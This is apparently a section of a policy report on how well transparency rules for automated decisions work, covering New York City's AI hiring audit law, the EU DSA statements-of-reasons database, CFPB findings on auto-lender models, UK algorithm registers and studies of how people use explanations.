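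Many employers may be breaking the law, but these figures don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the test and doesn't have to publish its answer.

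An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Compliance with the audit rule among the 267 employers could be anywhere from 5%, if all of them used a covered tool, to 100%, if only the 14 that posted an audit did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

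This is a drafting failure. The city could have required every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software, and to include its reason if it considers the software exempt. An employer that published nothing would then clearly be in breach, and an inspector could check the reasons that others gave.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but they counted individual ratios, and one audit contains many.

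Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one, the auditor produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

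Most audits (83%) also lacked the race or sex of some candidates. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 20 people whose sex the employer did not know, and all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 120 women and the ratio falls to 0.67, but if it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing people resembled the other candidates.

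The law allows most of this, so stricter enforcement would not have changed it. One exception is the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose but the researchers could not find for 86% of the audits.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

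Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. Both write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits. They report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The department's review therefore could not have found an employer that had published no audit.

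The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relies mainly on complaints and receives almost none, so it would have little evidence even if breaches were common. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint.

Wright and colleagues blame this passivity on the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations, and the department's reply supports that conclusion because it cited a lack of resources, not powers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

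### Giving reasons by the billion

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a much larger test. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons and submit that statement, without personal data, to a public database. A stored copy of the counter on the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms in 180 days, or almost 240 per second. Platforms marked 42% of the decisions as fully automated.

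Many of the statements contain almost no information. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study of the database, found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms left the optional field for a link to the rule empty 99.9% of the time. Google Shopping described the facts with the same text in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it considers, such as product data and website quality. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. If the bank in the running example followed Google Shopping's approach, it would tell every refused applicant that it considers various information, including income and account data.

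Platforms can give more specific explanations. AliExpress, for instance, told sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name for a particular product, an error they can correct. It gave detailed explanations in 173,292 statements about illegal content, although most were in Chinese.

The database may make platforms look worse than they are. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it leaves out the user's options for redress, so an entry is only part of the notice. A user may also see the removed post next to the reason, which would make a short reason easier to understand. *Record Sufficiency*, a November 2026 paper that graded 25 real database entries, also did not examine the statements as users received them. These studies show what the public can learn from the database but are weaker evidence of what users were told.

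Part of the vagueness comes from the DSA, which requires statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but provides no benchmark. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the database's categories add to the problem. A platform has to choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of its terms. The catch-all has subcategories, such as age restrictions and prohibited goods, that also fall under more specific categories. A platform that removes an advert for a banned product can therefore truthfully choose either the catch-all or a more specific category, and it has no guidance on which to prefer. The Commission's counter lists the catch-all as the most common violation.

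Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to compare the categories with the terms of 31 services. That evidence is weaker, because in a small sample fewer than a third of the model's category labels matched a human reader's. The overlap is still visible in the published categories. A required field naming the clause that the user broke would remove much of the ambiguity.

### Missing and contradictory statements

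Other failures are plain breaches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports. Those reports had to follow a common template for the first time.

The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn usually submitted them on the day of the decision. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, which submitted nothing on 52 days.

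The two sources often contradicted each other. The table compares the actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
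| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Platforms may have filed some of these actions under other headings in the database, but that cannot explain the gaps at Snapchat and YouTube. Snapchat's 0.69 million statements were 28.2% of everything it submitted, so its total was under 2.5 million. YouTube submitted about 52 million, but about 49 million of these concerned adverts. The remaining 3 million or so cannot include the nearly 30 million missing actions.

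Platforms also misreported how they made decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* had noted the same contradiction in 2025, so it persisted despite the new template. The failure here lies in enforcement, because platforms are already required to disclose in each statement whether software made the decision, which is a simple matter of fact.

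The Commission takes a more favourable view, saying in its *Harmonised transparency reports* that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The common format helps, since Trujillo and colleagues could run their comparison by computer, but it does not resolve contradictions between figures.

The database is still better designed than New York's law. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered all 353 million statements that eight platforms submitted in the first 100 days, whereas Gerchick and colleagues needed more than a year to find 116 audits scattered across websites. *Trading nuance for scale*, which analysed 439 million statements, concludes that researchers and civil society can use the database despite its shortcomings. Outsiders can identify missing statements by comparing the central register with a second source, which they could not do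 in New York.

Researchers cannot check whether the reasons platforms give are true, because the database excludes the moderated content. A platform that invented a different, detailed reason for every removal would therefore do well in a study that measures how uniform the wording is.

### What examiners found at auto lenders

American bank examiners can test a lender's model as well as read the notices it sends to rejected applicants. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described examinations of auto lenders whose machine-learning models sometimes used more than 1,000 inputs. When these models led to a refusal, the lenders had to choose the principal reasons to list in the adverse action notice. Examiners found that the lenders had not validated that their methods for choosing these reasons produced accurate results.

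The CFPB does not name the lenders, say how many there were, or report how many notices were wrong. It writes about institutions in the plural even when a finding concerns only one. A lender that never tested its method may still have sent accurate reasons, but neither it nor its customers had good grounds for relying on them.

The examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

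The rule that reasons must be accurate was clear enough, but it was weakly enforced. Lenders had been using untested methods until an examiner arrived. Four months later, the CFPB withdrew the circular in which it had told lenders to validate such methods.

### Public registers and voluntary disclosure

UK government departments had published only 33 records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The standard had appeared more than three years earlier and had been mandatory for central departments for about a year.

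As in New York, it is hard to tell whether thirty-three is most of the tools that should be on the register or a small fraction without a full list of them. The committee treated the figure as a sign of slow progress, which is reasonable given that the government uses algorithms in tax, benefits and immigration. The standard is government policy but carries no penalty, so a department that publishes late faces little more than embarrassment.

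By one measure, companies that develop general-purpose AI models disclose less on average than they did in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores these companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

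The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies since 2024, so part of the fall reflects those changes. The spread between companies is more informative because all of them were scored on the same indicators in the same year. IBM's score suggests that the others could disclose much more if they chose to. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. A bank that uses one of these models to read payslips would particularly want to know about the data and about errors in use.

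### What people receive and what they do with it

Few studies have examined what companies send to customers who ask how an automated decision works. For a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues worked with volunteer customers to send requests citing the GDPR to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, asking how they set premiums. The replies had gaps, and the researchers thought that differences between the language versions of the GDPR might lead to different interpretations.

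The law's wording and the insurers could both be to blame for the poor replies. The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions with significant effects, and an insurer could argue that setting a premium is not such a decision. The requests also predate the 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" includes. Repeating the study would show whether the ruling has improved the replies.

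People contest automated decisions when it is easy. According to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal appeals, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. This is probably the clearest benefit of the DSA for individuals.

The figures don't show that the statements of reasons helped. A user who is sure that a post was harmless can appeal without understanding why the platform removed it, and platforms let users appeal through their own systems at little cost. The 30% figure also doesn't cover decisions that nobody contested. But it suggests that a low-cost review can correct many errors even when the reasons are poor. A refused loan applicant may need better reasons than a social media user, because she usually cannot see the figures the bank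 relied on.

Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of an appeal button. In 2022 Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Some received counterfactual explanations, some causal explanations that gave the reason for a decision, and others no explanation. Those given counterfactual explanations predicted the decisions better than those given none, but no better than those given causal ones. Volunteers nevertheless found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more.

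A regulator that only asked customers whether they liked their letters would therefore get a misleading result. The volunteers also found explanations involving quantities harder to understand than those involving categories, which is a problem for lenders because income and savings are quantities. The experiment measured whether people could predict a system's decisions, not whether they could spot a mistake or win an appeal. So it supports testing letters on readers, but it doesn't show which letter would help someone contest a refusal.

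Explanations can also mislead the staff who are supposed to catch errors. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If loan officers react the same way, showing them reasons with every score could make a bank's human review less effective. Stricter enforcement of a duty to explain would not solve this. The bank would have to test whether its officers still overturn wrong scores, for example by mixing applications with known errors into their normal files.
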